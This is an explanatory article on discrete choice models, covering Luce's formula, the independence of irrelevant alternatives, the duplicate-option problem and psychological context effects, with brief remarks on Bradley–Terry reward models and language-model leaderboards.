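# Duplicate options, independence of irrelevant alternatives and similarity-aware models of choice

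## What does a standard choice model predict when an option is duplicated?

Discrete choice models are mathematical rules for predicting which option a person will pick from a limited set, such as ways of getting to work, brands of coffee or records on a shelf. Economists, psychologists, transport planners and computer scientists use them to forecast behaviour and to infer from it what people value. Many of these models build on a formula that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It is short and easy to fit to data, but within a year a critic pointed out a defect. The formula treats an exact copy of an existing option as another independent option, so adding the copy lowers the predicted share of every other option, including those that do not resemble it.

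The predictions are probabilities because people choose inconsistently. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when offered the same set of options again. A probability can also describe a population. If half of a town's commuters drive, each commuter may drive on some mornings and not others, or half of them may always drive and the other half never. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that one person whose tastes vary from occasion to occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes.

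### The Luce formula and its names

A menu, or choice set, is the collection of options open to the chooser on one occasion. A choice model gives every option on every menu a probability, and the probabilities on a menu add up to 1. In Luce's model each option *a* has a fixed positive weight *v*(*a*), which measures how attractive it is, and people choose options in proportion to their weights:

P(*a* from menu *M*) = *v*(*a*) / Σ *v*(*b*), where the sum runs over every option *b* on *M*, including *a* itself.

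Three options with weights 3, 2 and 1 therefore get probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so doubling all the weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. The best option is chosen most often, but not every time, as it would be in a textbook model of a perfectly rational consumer.

Weights have to be positive, but the reward *R*(*a*), which measures how good option *a* is, can be negative. Models therefore usually set the option's weight to exp(β*R*(*a*)), which is always positive. The constant β controls how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the option with the highest reward almost every time. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an option's weight by about 2.72.

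The formula has a different name in nearly every field that uses it. Econometricians call it multinomial logit, usually with the reward (they say "utility") written as a weighted sum of measured attributes such as fare and travel time. Researchers in robotics call it the Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose expression for the states of a warm gas has the same shape. When the menu holds only two options the formula reduces to

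P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))),

and statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. The mathematics is the same under all these names, which is why a fault that an economist found in 1960 matters to people who train chatbots.

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula and leaves *v*(*a*)/*v*(*b*), so the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. (Voting theorists use the same phrase for a different condition.) Luce started by requiring constant odds and derived the formula from that requirement, as the lecture notes of the statistician Germán Rodríguez explain.

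### The car and the two buses

Suppose a traveller can go to work by car or by blue bus and finds them equally attractive. Both have a weight of 1, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus that runs at the same times over the same route for the same fare, and the traveller does not care about colour. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a page from a transport-simulation textbook, stipulates that the two buses have exactly the same service characteristics. This assumption matters because a real second bus might shorten the wait or relieve crowding, which would be a sensible reason to leave the car at home.

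The red bus is as attractive as the blue one, so its weight is also 1. The menu now has three options, each with a weight of 1.

| Menu | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| All three, by the Luce formula | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three, as one would expect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

According to the formula, adding a red bus that differs from the blue bus only in colour raises the share of travellers who go by bus from a half to two thirds. The red bus draws half of its passengers from the blue bus and half from the car. Common sense suggests that all of them would come from the blue bus. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) gives the same expected result, in which the red bus leaves the car's probability unchanged and halves the blue bus's.

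The error grows with the number of copies. The car's predicted share against *n* identical buses is 1/(*n* + 1), so nine colours of bus would reduce it to a tenth. The share falls even though nothing about the traveller has changed, because "the bus" is now split into more options, and analysts often choose how finely to split it for convenience.

No single set of weights in the Luce model gives an even split between the car and the blue bus and also gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 once the red bus is added. If the car has a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 1/2, the three-option menu comes out right, but weights stay fixed from one menu to the next, so the blue bus would get only 1/3 against the car when the red bus is unavailable. An even three-way split might be a fair guess if the new option were a bicycle path and people liked cycling as much as driving or taking the bus. The formula gives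 the same answer for the bicycle as for the red bus because it uses only weights, which carry no information about what an option resembles. In McFadden's description, the model gives two options too high a joint probability when people see them as similar and not as independent.

### Debreu's recordings

The example was originally about records, not buses. The economist Gérard Debreu gave it as a counterexample in his 1960 review of Luce's book *Individual Choice Behavior* in the *American Economic Review*. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage at length. A person is choosing a record to listen to from among three: the Debussy quartet, and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener chooses the Debussy with probability 3/5 when it is offered with either one of the Beethovens,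 and chooses each Beethoven with probability 1/2 when offered only the two Beethovens.

The Luce model reproduces the choice probabilities for all three pairs if the Debussy has a weight of 3 and each Beethoven recording has a weight of 2. The problem appears only when all three records are offered together. The weights then add up to 7, so the model gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. One would expect it to stay at 3/5, with the other 2/5 split evenly between the two Beethoven recordings.

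Debreu's example is in one respect stronger than the bus example, because the model predicts that adding a duplicate reverses a preference. Offered a Debussy recording and a Beethoven recording, the listener prefers the Debussy. If he is also offered a second Beethoven recording, which has a different conductor and which he likes as much as the first, the model predicts that he will choose Beethoven with probability 4/7 and Debussy with probability 3/7. It is hard to see why a second conductor should reverse his preference.

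Debreu's example was a thought experiment with invented probabilities, and it relies on the reader's sense of what a listener would do. Kruis and colleagues add that later experiments of a similar kind have supported the intuition, though how closely real choices follow it is an empirical question.

Vehicles entered the example when McFadden and other transport researchers applied Luce's formula to commuting. In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden described the gravity model, which city planners relied on in 1970. Planners divided a city into small zones, surveyed households about their trips and added up the answers to get flows of travel between zones. He thought this too coarse to predict how people choose between car, bus and train, and it contained no account of behaviour. A model of individual choice might forecast what would happen if a city added a bus line or a rail system.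 That meant predicting how choices change when a new option is added, the kind of prediction that Debreu had attacked.

The details of the example vary between sources. In his 1976 survey, McFadden uses a pony and two bicycles of different colours, and works out probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Rodríguez replaces the car with a train, which half the passengers take. Gul and colleagues also use a train, and report that practitioners who estimate choice models call the difficulty the "duplicates problem".

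### From choices back to values

The model predicts choices from weights, but it is also often used in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. A researcher observes what people choose, assumes that they choose as the formula describes, and looks for the rewards that would make the observed choices most probable. This is easy under the Luce model. If people choose *a* twice as often as *b* from the same menu, then *a* has twice the weight, and (with β = 1) its reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The researcher doesn't have to ask people how much they value each option, which they may find hard to put into numbers.

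The method depends on the accuracy of its choice model. Suppose 100 travellers would divide evenly between the car and a single bus. When there are two identical buses, common sense suggests that 50 will drive, 25 will take the blue bus and 25 will take the red. An analyst who fits the Luce formula to these counts will conclude that the car has twice the weight of either bus. But the travellers like each bus as much as the car, and each bus has a lower count only because the bus passengers are split between the two.

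The same thing happens to a learner that uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable one of them made the observation. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between "the car and the buses are equally good" and "the car has twice the weight of a bus". Under the Luce formula, a traveller drives with probability 1/3 if the options are equally good and 1/2 if the car is better, so each driver multiplies the odds in favour of "better" by 3/2. Each bus passenger multiplies them by 3/4, since the probability of taking a given bus is 1/3 if the options are equally good and 1/4 if the car is better. After 50 drivers and 50 passengers, the odds are about 361 to 1 that the car is better, which is false. If the learner had counted the two buses as one option, the same hundred choices would have led to odds of about 361 to 1 that the car and the buses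 are equally good.

More data will not help here. Another hundred choices would leave the mistaken learner surer still.

The mistake is hard to spot because the fitted model describes the hundred choices perfectly. With a free weight for each option, the Luce formula can match the shares on any one menu. The false belief leads to errors when somebody uses the weights on a different menu or treats them as a measure of what people want. If the company withdraws the red bus, the analyst will forecast that two thirds of the travellers will drive, but only half will.

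The inferred preference between two options can even reverse when duplicates are added. In an example that Gul and colleagues adapt from Debreu, people choose between a train and buses of three different colours. When only one bus is available, they choose it over the train with probability 0.6. When all three are available, they choose each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. An analyst would infer from the two-option menus that a bus has one and a half times the weight of the train, but would infer from the four-option menu, using the same formula, that the train has twice the weight of a bus.

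### Where the problem arises

Travel demand is the oldest application, and transport agencies do introduce new services that closely resemble existing ones, as in the bus example. In marketing, a firm that launches a second flavour of its own yoghurt needs to know whether the buyers will come from competitors or from its first flavour. The Luce formula predicts that they will come from every product in proportion to its existing share. McFadden lists other decisions that economists had begun to study with these models by the mid-1970s, including occupation, family size, where to live and which brand of durable goods to buy. In most of these decisions, some options are much more alike than others.

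Near-duplicate options are common in robotics. A robot that learns by watching a person may treat the person's whole movement, called a trajectory, as one option among all the possible movements. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can pass to the left or to the right on the way to a goal, both ways being equally good. The Boltzmann model gives the left path a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, close to the one already there, that probability falls to 0.25. The paper concedes that this example looks artificial but argues that it is typical, because the possible movements of an arm form a continuum. Nearly every path therefore has close neighbours, but some have far more than others, and a path that squeezes between two obstacles has few. A robot that uses the model to infer rewards from a person's movements can then mistake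 the number of similar paths for evidence of what the person likes.

The newest application is training language models. Companies show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model, a function that tends to give preferred answers higher scores. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), most of the reward models used to train chatbots from human feedback use the Bradley–Terry formula. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, also uses it.

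Debreu's example needs a third option, the car, from which a second bus can take passengers, so it cannot arise in its original form when there are only two answers to choose from. Similarity can still cause problems, because a person comparing two near-copies judges them on the few details in which they differ. Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes between closely related language models are more lopsided than the models' overall scores imply. They leave it as a hypothesis that the same holds for reward models, because the Arena scores a language model across many requests while a reward model scores one answer to one request. They note, however, that the training pairs often include two answers from the same language model, which are about as close to duplicates as such data get.

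## Why must the Luce model split probability this way?

Luce's requirement of constant odds has an equivalent form, the choice axiom, and in this form it is easier to see where the bus example goes wrong. Take a menu *A* and a smaller menu *B* whose options all belong to *A*. For every option *a* in *B*, the axiom requires that

P(*a* from *A*) = P(*a* from *B*) × P(*B* from *A*),

where P(*B* from *A*) is the probability that a person choosing from the whole of *A* ends up with something in *B*. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, read this as a choice in two steps: the person first narrows *A* down to *B*, then chooses from *B* as if it were the whole menu. The equation has to hold for every possible *B*, however arbitrary the grouping.

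The figures that common sense expects (1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus) satisfy the equation when the two buses are grouped together, but can fail it when they are separated. Let *B* be the two buses. Half the travellers go by bus, and half of those take the blue one, so the equation gives the blue bus 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as expected. Now let *B* be the car and the blue bus. Three quarters of the travellers use one or the other, and travellers split evenly between these two when they are the only options, so the equation gives the blue bus 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 instead of 1/4.

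### Axiom, odds and weights

If every probability is above zero, the choice axiom, constant odds and fixed weights are equivalent assumptions. The proof takes three steps.

1. The axiom implies constant odds. Let *B* contain just two options, *a* and *b*. The axiom writes both P(*a* from *A*) and P(*b* from *A*) as a probability from the pair times the same factor, P(*B* from *A*). Dividing one by the other cancels that factor, so the odds on the large menu equal the odds on the pair.
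2. Constant odds imply weights. Pick any option *r*, give it a weight of 1, and give every other option a weight equal to its odds against *r*. On a menu that includes *r*, each option's probability is then its weight times P(*r*). The probabilities add up to 1, so P(*r*) is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, and the Luce formula follows. If the menu lacks *r*, add it, work out the odds between the other options, and take it away again. Those odds stay the same.
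3. Weights imply the axiom. Write *V*(*A*) for the total weight on menu *A*. Then *v*(*a*)/*V*(*A*) equals *v*(*a*)/*V*(*B*) times *V*(*B*)/*V*(*A*), which is the axiom.

Adding the red bus changes the expected odds between the car and the blue bus, so no set of weights fits both menus. If the car has a weight of 1 and the buses have equal weights, the best compromise is a weight of about 0.71 for each bus. The car then gets 59% against one bus and 41% against two, when it should get 50% both times.

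Changing the formula while keeping one score per option does not help either. McFadden proves this with his pony and two bicycles, and the same argument applies to the car and buses. Suppose a model computes every probability from the single scores of the options on the menu. On the full menu, the car should have probability 1/2 and the blue bus 1/4, so the car must have the higher score. The red bus should then be chosen less often against the car than against the blue bus. But travellers split evenly in both of those pairs. Any model that handles duplicates therefore needs information besides how good each option is.

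### How much the copies add

The size of the error has a simple expression when the weights are exponentiated rewards. Suppose a menu includes *n* copies of an option with reward *u*. Their combined weight is

*n* × exp(β*u*) = exp(β(*u* + (ln *n*)/β)),

so together they compete exactly as a single option with reward *u* + (ln *n*)/β would. The noisier people's choices are (the smaller β is), the larger the bonus for copies.

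Suppose the reward is travel time saved, in minutes, and β is 0.1. Adding a second, identical bus then has the same effect on the forecast as making the only bus 6.9 minutes faster. Each further doubling of the number of buses is equivalent to saving another 6.9 minutes. A planner would probably notice the problem if they had to defend the forecast in minutes, but it is usually presented as a market share.

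Because the logarithm grows slowly, a good option has some protection against many poor ones. If the car is better than the bus by an amount Δ, it takes exp(βΔ) copies of the bus for their combined probability to equal the car's. With β = 1 and Δ = 3 that is about 20 copies, and with β = 2 it is about 400. The car has no such protection against buses that are equally good. The bonus in reward shrinks as β grows, but two buses that each match the car still get two thirds of the travellers at any β.

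In some problems the bonus is deserved. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* considers people choosing a home among many communities. A community with a thousand dwellings gives a buyer more chances of finding a suitable one than a community with ten, so its size ought to count in its favour. McFadden describes a study of Washington, D.C., by the transport researcher Steven Lerman, which adds the logarithm of the number of dwellings to each census tract's score. The study estimates the multiplier on that logarithm from the data. A multiplier of 1 gives the tract the full bonus of the Luce model. With a multiplier near 0, the tract's dwellings count as so alike that a thousand of them are hardly better than one.

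### A fresh draw of luck for every copy

Homes differ in ways that matter to buyers but that no survey records. A random utility model represents these unrecorded differences by giving each option a total value equal to its reward plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, with random parts that follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The Luce formula results if the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution instead, under which the probability that a random part is at most *x* is exp(−exp(−β*x*)).

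Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that he credits to the psychologists Holman and Marley. It turns the choice into a race between alarm clocks. A Gumbel random part is −(ln *Y*)/β, where *Y* is a random waiting time of the sort that describes radioactive decay: the chance that the wait ends in the next instant never changes. The total *R*(*a*) + ε(*a*) is the highest on the menu exactly when *Y*(*a*)/*v*(*a*) is the lowest, with *v*(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)). So each option has a clock that rings at rate *v*(*a*), and the person takes the option whose clock rings first. The probability that *a* rings first is

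∫ *v*(*a*) exp(−*t* Σ *v*(*b*)) d*t* = *v*(*a*) / Σ *v*(*b*),

where the integral runs over all times *t* from zero up and the sums over every option on the menu. This is the Luce formula.

A red bus adds a second clock with the same rate as the blue bus's clock but independent timing. The first of two such clocks rings, on average, in half the time one would take, so the buses' share rises. The ln *n* bonus has the same origin, because the buses together get the better of two independent random draws. In general, the best of *n* independent Gumbel draws also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by exactly (ln *n*)/β.

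Independence is hard to believe here because the random part represents whatever the analyst has not measured, such as the walk to the stop, a dislike of crowds or the wish to read on the way. A traveller who dislikes crowds dislikes them on both buses. McFadden argues more generally that the constant-odds property becomes implausible wherever the random parts are unlikely to be independent.

If three options are equally good and their random parts are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry. This holds for normal draws as well as Gumbel ones. Yellott points out that adding the same random amount to every option leaves each comparison, and so each choice probability, unchanged. To avoid the equal split, the buses must share a random component that the car does not, which models with correlated errors allow.

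The Luce model treats two buses as separate options, however similar they become. If the company repaints the red bus in small steps until it matches the blue one, the car's share stays at 1/3 throughout. If the analyst then counts the two buses as one option, the car's share jumps to 1/2. In *Average choice*, Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015) derive a jump of this kind from the Luce model for options described by continuous attributes and connect it with Debreu's example.

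The same thing can happen when an analyst only relabels people. Galichon and Salanié (2019), in *Labeling Dependence in Separable Matching Markets*, study a model of marriage in which each person has a separate random taste for each type of partner. They start with two types, people with and without a college degree, and then divide the graduates by whether their graduation ceremony fell on an odd or an even date, which nobody in the model cares about. Their example has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each have degrees. The split still lowers the predicted number of single people, both with and without degrees, because it gives everyone an extra random draw.

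### Who loses passengers when an option improves

The independent draws also govern what the model predicts when an existing option gets better. If the reward of option *y* rises slightly, the proportional change in the probability of any other option *x* is

∂ ln P(*x*) / ∂*R*(*y*) = −β P(*y*).

The right-hand side does not depend on *x*, so every rival loses the same percentage of its customers, whether or not it resembles the option that improved. Economists say that the cross-elasticities are equal. Galichon and Salanié call this a very unappealing restriction on a model of demand.

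In the earlier example, the analyst fitted weights of 2, 1 and 1 to 50 drivers and 25 passengers on each bus. If the company improves the red bus enough to double its weight, the model forecasts 40 drivers, 20 passengers on the blue bus and 40 on the red. The car and the blue bus each lose a fifth of their travellers, but the car started with more, so it supplies ten of the red bus's fifteen new passengers and the blue bus only five. One would expect most of the new passengers to come from the blue bus. Such forecasts matter to a planner who wants to know whether a better bus service will reduce traffic.

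### Copying everything and copying one thing

The Luce model handles duplicates well when every option is duplicated the same number of times. Yellott imagines a person who may take one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the menu instead has *k* identical servings of each drink, it seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee, whichever cup it is, should stay the same. It does in the Luce model, because multiplying the total weight of each drink by *k* doesn't change the ratios between them.

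Yellott proved that, among models with independent random parts that all follow one distribution, only those with Gumbel random parts have this property for every *k* and every set of rewards. The person compares the luckiest cup of coffee with the luckiest cup of tea and the luckiest glass of milk. For the probabilities to stay the same, the distribution of the best of *k* draws must be the original distribution shifted along the axis, and this is true only of the Gumbel. The best of many normal draws varies less than a single draw, so with normal random parts, adding more cups of each drink would make choices less noisy and raise the share of the favourite. If the random parts had an upper limit, the best draw for every drink would approach that limit as *k* grew, and the probability of choosing the favourite would approach one.

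Copying only the coffee raises its probability, while copying every drink equally leaves it unchanged. Let the weights be 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for milk, so that coffee has a probability of 1/2. With ten of each drink, its probability is still 30/60. With ten cups of coffee, one of tea and one glass of milk, it is 30/33, or 91%. The bonus of (ln 10)/β cancels when all three drinks receive it, but not when only coffee does.

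Yellott's theorem explains why the Gumbel distribution is special in this theory, but it is a weak argument for using the Luce model when there are duplicates. A rule that counted identical cups as one option would also leave the coffee drinker's probabilities unchanged when everything is copied, and it would leave them unchanged when only the coffee is copied. The theorem excludes that rule by assumption, because it applies only to models in which each cup has its own independent draw.

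### Three properties with one name

Economists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several conditions, whose history Galichon and Salanié trace. Debreu's objection applies only to Luce's, which concerns the odds in one person's choices, or in a population's. Under John Nash's condition, from his 1950 paper on bargaining, the best option on a large menu remains the best on a smaller one if it is still available. Amartya Sen later discussed this contraction property as "condition α". Kenneth Arrow's 1951 condition, which concerns voting, requires that a society's ranking of two candidates depend only on how its members rank those two. (Duplicate candidates, or clones, cause separate difficulties in elections.)

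A population can violate Luce's condition even though every member obeys Nash's. Suppose half the travellers always prefer the car to either bus. A quarter prefer the blue bus, then the red, then the car, and the remaining quarter prefer the red bus, then the blue, then the car. When the red bus is not running, those who like it best take the blue one, so the car and the blue bus each get half the travellers. When all three are available, the car gets half and each bus gets a quarter. These are the expected shares, and everyone's preferences are fixed and consistent, so violating Luce's condition doesn't mean that anyone is choosing badly.

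Luce saw his axiom as closely linked to rational choice, and in 1977 he described it as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow some probabilities to be zero, and prove that the axiom then has two components. First, the options a person ever picks from a menu must be those that rank highest under some fixed preference. This is a standard test of rationality and includes Nash's property. Second, when several options tie for the top, the person must choose among them by the Luce formula. If the traveller likes the car and both buses equally, and sometimes takes each, the expected probabilities satisfy the first component and violate only the second, which is a rule for breaking ties.

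### The case for constant odds

Constant odds are a reasonable assumption when the options are distinct, meaning that the analyst can't learn anything about one option's unmeasured merits from another's. It is then correct to model luck as a separate draw for each option. Constant odds also let us say that people prefer one option to another without mentioning the rest of the menu. Gul and colleagues define the preferred option as the one people would choose more often if each were offered separately alongside the same competitors. They prove that when the available options are varied enough, the Luce rule is the only one under which this preference never depends on which competitors are used.

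The Luce model also has a practical advantage. A family looking for a house may have thousands to choose from, and no researcher can record the features of all of them. McFadden shows that under the Luce model, the researcher can instead take the house that each family chose, add a few others at random, and estimate the model as if the family had chosen from this short list. The odds among the listed houses are the same as on the full menu, so the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows. If some houses are more likely than others to produce a given short list, for instance because the researcher draws one from each neighbourhood and the neighbourhoods differ in size, a known correction to each house's score removes the bias. The method relies on constant odds, so estimates from the short list can be wrong if houses in one neighbourhood share some unrecorded attraction.

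The assumption lets a researcher predict choices from menus that nobody has observed. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) ask what can be learned when data exist for only some menus. If the only observed menus are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*, *e*}, the weights in one can't be compared with those in the other. If a chain of overlapping menus links all the options, the data determine their relative weights and therefore the choice probabilities on every other menu. The paper also gives a test of the Luce model that works for any collection of menus. It uses circuits that start and end at the same option, where each step joins two options on the same observed menu. Under the Luce model, multiplying the probabilities of choosing the first option in each step, from that step's menu, gives the same result as multiplying the probabilities of choosing the second.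 This holds for every such circuit.

The test can miss a duplicate if a researcher has data only on the three possible pairs of car, blue bus and red bus. Every probability is then 1/2, the products agree and the Luce model fits perfectly. A circuit that goes from the car to the blue bus on the two-option menu and back on the three-option menu gives 1/2 × 1/4 in one direction and 1/2 × 1/2 in the other. The products differ by a factor of two, but a researcher can detect this only with data from the larger menu. Smaller departures from the model are harder to find. Ahn and colleagues note that Luce thought a reliable test of his axiom would need samples of several thousand choices, because a ratio of two estimated probabilities is very noisy.

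Constant odds can also hold within one stage of a decision even when they fail for the decision as a whole. A traveller might first decide between driving and taking the bus, and then pick a bus. The Luce formula, applied to each stage separately, gives 1/2 for the car and 1/2 × 1/2 for each bus. McFadden uses this structure for housing, where a family chooses a community and then a dwelling inside it. The odds between two dwellings in the same community stay constant whatever happens elsewhere, while the odds between dwellings in different communities can change as either community grows. The analyst has to know how to divide the decision into stages, which seems obvious for buses and cars.

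## How do people choose when a menu contains similar options?

The expected shares in the bus example come from intuition, and psychologists have since compared such intuitions with real choices. In *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) started from a similar example, in which someone who usually picks tea over coffee is offered one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. They did not think this person would choose coffee more often than tea, although the Luce model allows this reversal, as it does with Debreu's two Beethoven recordings. Their experiment used wagers instead of drinks. The psychologist Amos Tversky later cited it as evidence against every model that gives each option a single score, including Luce's.

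In an experiment Tversky published in 1972, eight people made the same choices many times, so he could estimate each person's choice probabilities separately. In three separate tasks, they judged which pattern contained the most dots, chose among gambles with different prizes and chances of winning, and compared college applicants by their scores for intelligence and motivation. The menus of three included two similar options and one that differed from both, such as two gambles with a small chance of a large prize and one with a good chance of a small prize.

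The Luce formula worked well for the dot patterns, accurately predicting choices among three options from choices between pairs. For the gambles and the applicants, it underestimated how often people would choose the option unlike the other two. A possible reason is that the dot task has a correct answer on a single scale, while gambles and applicants require people to weigh one merit against another. Two gambles with similar odds would then appeal to a person when they are in the same mood.

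### The similarity effect

Psychologists call this finding the similarity effect: a new option takes choices mostly from the options it resembles. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, give Tversky's hypothesis in exact form. Let *x* and *y* be similar, let *z* differ from both, and let *T* be the menu with all three. Adding *y* should reduce *x*'s share of the choices that go to either *x* or *z*:

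P(*x* from {*x*, *z*}) > P(*x* from *T*) / (P(*x* from *T*) + P(*z* from *T*)).

The inequality should also hold with *x* and *y* exchanged. Under the Luce model, its two sides are equal. If the car is *z* and the blue bus is *x*, the expected shares give 1/2 on the left and 1/3 on the right, which satisfies the inequality.

Choices can show a similarity effect even when they depart only slightly from the Luce model. Suppose the car kept 35% of travellers after the red bus arrived, and the buses split the rest. That would count as a similarity effect, although 35% is much closer to the Luce model's prediction of 33% than to the common-sense answer of 50%. A similarity effect therefore shows that the new option draws more from the similar option than the model predicts, but it doesn't show whether people treat the two as one.

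Davis-Stober and colleagues add that much of Tversky's evidence supports only one of the two inequalities. One of the similar options lost more than its share when the second was added, but the second did not reliably lose more than its share when the first was added. They also point out that Tversky's hypothesis concerns one person's repeated choices, while many later studies pool choices from many people. A population can show the effect when none of its members does, as with the commuters with fixed preferences in the previous section, and it can fail to show the effect even when every member does.

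### When a worse neighbour helps

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a variant of Debreu's example with a pony and two bicycles, one of which is slightly better because it has a speedometer. Anyone who wants a bicycle will presumably take the one with the speedometer, but Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that an option like the plain bicycle can still matter a good deal. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals, but not clearly worse than the other, can raise the share of the rival that beats it. This is called the attraction effect, and the added option is called a decoy.

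Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, illustrate it with laptops.

| | Laptop A | Laptop B | Decoy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 lb | 3 lb | 3.5 lb |
| Display | 15 in | 13 in | 13 in |

Suppose a buyer cannot decide between A, which has a larger screen, and B, which is lighter. Adding a third option, D, with the same screen size as B but more weight, makes people more likely to buy B. B is clearly better than D, while A has a larger screen than D but is much heavier. Researchers have found this effect in choices among gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates.

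D is close to B in both weight and screen size, so under the similarity hypothesis D should take more buyers from B than from A. The attraction effect goes the other way, and the full title of the paper by Huber and colleagues describes their result as a violation of the similarity hypothesis. This is a problem for modellers, because a correction that groups B with D as near-duplicates protects A from losing buyers, but A is the laptop that actually loses them.

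The compromise effect also favours the option next to the new one. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, offered people cameras that ranged from cheap and basic to expensive and good. People were roughly indifferent when they saw only two of the cameras, but when they saw all three, they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. Adding a more expensive model can thus make the previously most expensive one look like a moderate choice, even if the two are fairly similar.

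The definitions of the similarity and compromise effects can conflict in a single menu. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that a middle option may lie closer to one extreme than to the other. Adding the nearer extreme should then lower the middle option's relative share under the similarity effect but raise it under the compromise effect. An experimenter who has not decided in advance which effect should apply can explain either result.

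### Regularity and random utility

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an existing option. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity because adding the red bus should draw passengers from the blue bus and not from the car, so neither existing option's share rises. The attraction effect violates regularity if, say, the laptop buyer picks B 50% of the time without D and 60% of the time with D.

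All random utility models satisfy regularity, whatever the distribution of their random parts. Whenever B has a higher total utility than both A and D, it would also be chosen from a menu of just A and B. Adding D to that menu therefore cannot raise the probability that B is chosen.

This argument assumes only that the totals for A and B follow the same joint distribution whether or not D is available. The random parts need not be independent, so correlation between them, which can correct the prediction in the bus example, cannot make B's share rise when D is added. Rieskamp and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the more flexible random utility models that economists have developed since Luce.

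For adding D to make people choose B more often, a model has to let D's presence change how people value B. Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, allows this. In the theory, preference for each option builds up over time as attention moves from one attribute to another. At each moment, an option's preference falls by a multiple of its rivals' preferences, and the multiple is larger for more similar rivals. A clearly inferior option such as D can acquire a negative preference, and subtracting a multiple of a negative number raises its rivals' preferences. B gains the most because D is much more similar to B than to A.

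Many results called context effects do not require such an elaborate explanation. Suppose people divide evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive camera is added, 25% choose the cheap one, 45% the mid-priced one and 30% the expensive one. Among people who choose one of the original two, the mid-priced camera's share has risen from 50% to 64%, which violates the Luce model. But its share of all choices has fallen from 50% to 45%, which regularity permits.

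*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects had a robust influence on relative shares, such as the 50% to 64% above. The attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on an option's share of all choices. The evidence against constant odds is therefore much stronger than the evidence against random utility in general.

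Tests on individuals also find few clear violations of random utility. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose from every pair and every larger menu in a set of options, which let the researchers check all the conditions that random utility imposes. They found strong evidence against it for 4 of 141 participants. An economist who wants to forecast ordinary choices can reasonably keep a random utility model and drop the assumption that each option's utility is drawn independently. This approach is harder to justify when a shop deliberately lists an inferior product next to the one it wants to sell.

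### Which effect appears

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) reported all three effects in a single perceptual task that involved no preferences. Experiments of this kind ask people to pick the largest of several rectangles, with height and width in place of price and quality. If the effects arise there, they cannot depend only on how people reason about purchases. Later results from the rectangle task have been mixed, however. In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) write that no study using the task has found a significant compromise effect, and that the similarity effect has appeared strongly in both the expected and the opposite direction.

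In several of the studies that Spektor and colleagues review, people who show the attraction effect also tend to show the compromise effect but not the similarity effect. An average over participants can therefore hide two groups, one that becomes less likely to choose an option when a similar one is added and another that becomes more likely to choose it.

Layout can determine which effect appears. Spektor and colleagues compare experiments in which people saw the same options and attribute values in a table. The experiments differed only in whether the options were in rows or columns.

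| Effect | Each option in a row | Each option in a column |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Appears | Weak or absent |
| Compromise | Appears | Reverses |
| Similarity | Reverses | Appears |

In a reversed similarity effect, the new option takes proportionally more from the option it does *not* resemble. In the bus example, the car's share would fall below even the 1/3 that the Luce model predicts. It is surprising that turning a table on its side could do this, because standard choice models don't include a table's orientation. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* proposes that the layout changes which options and attributes people compare, and that the comparisons they spend time on shape their choice.

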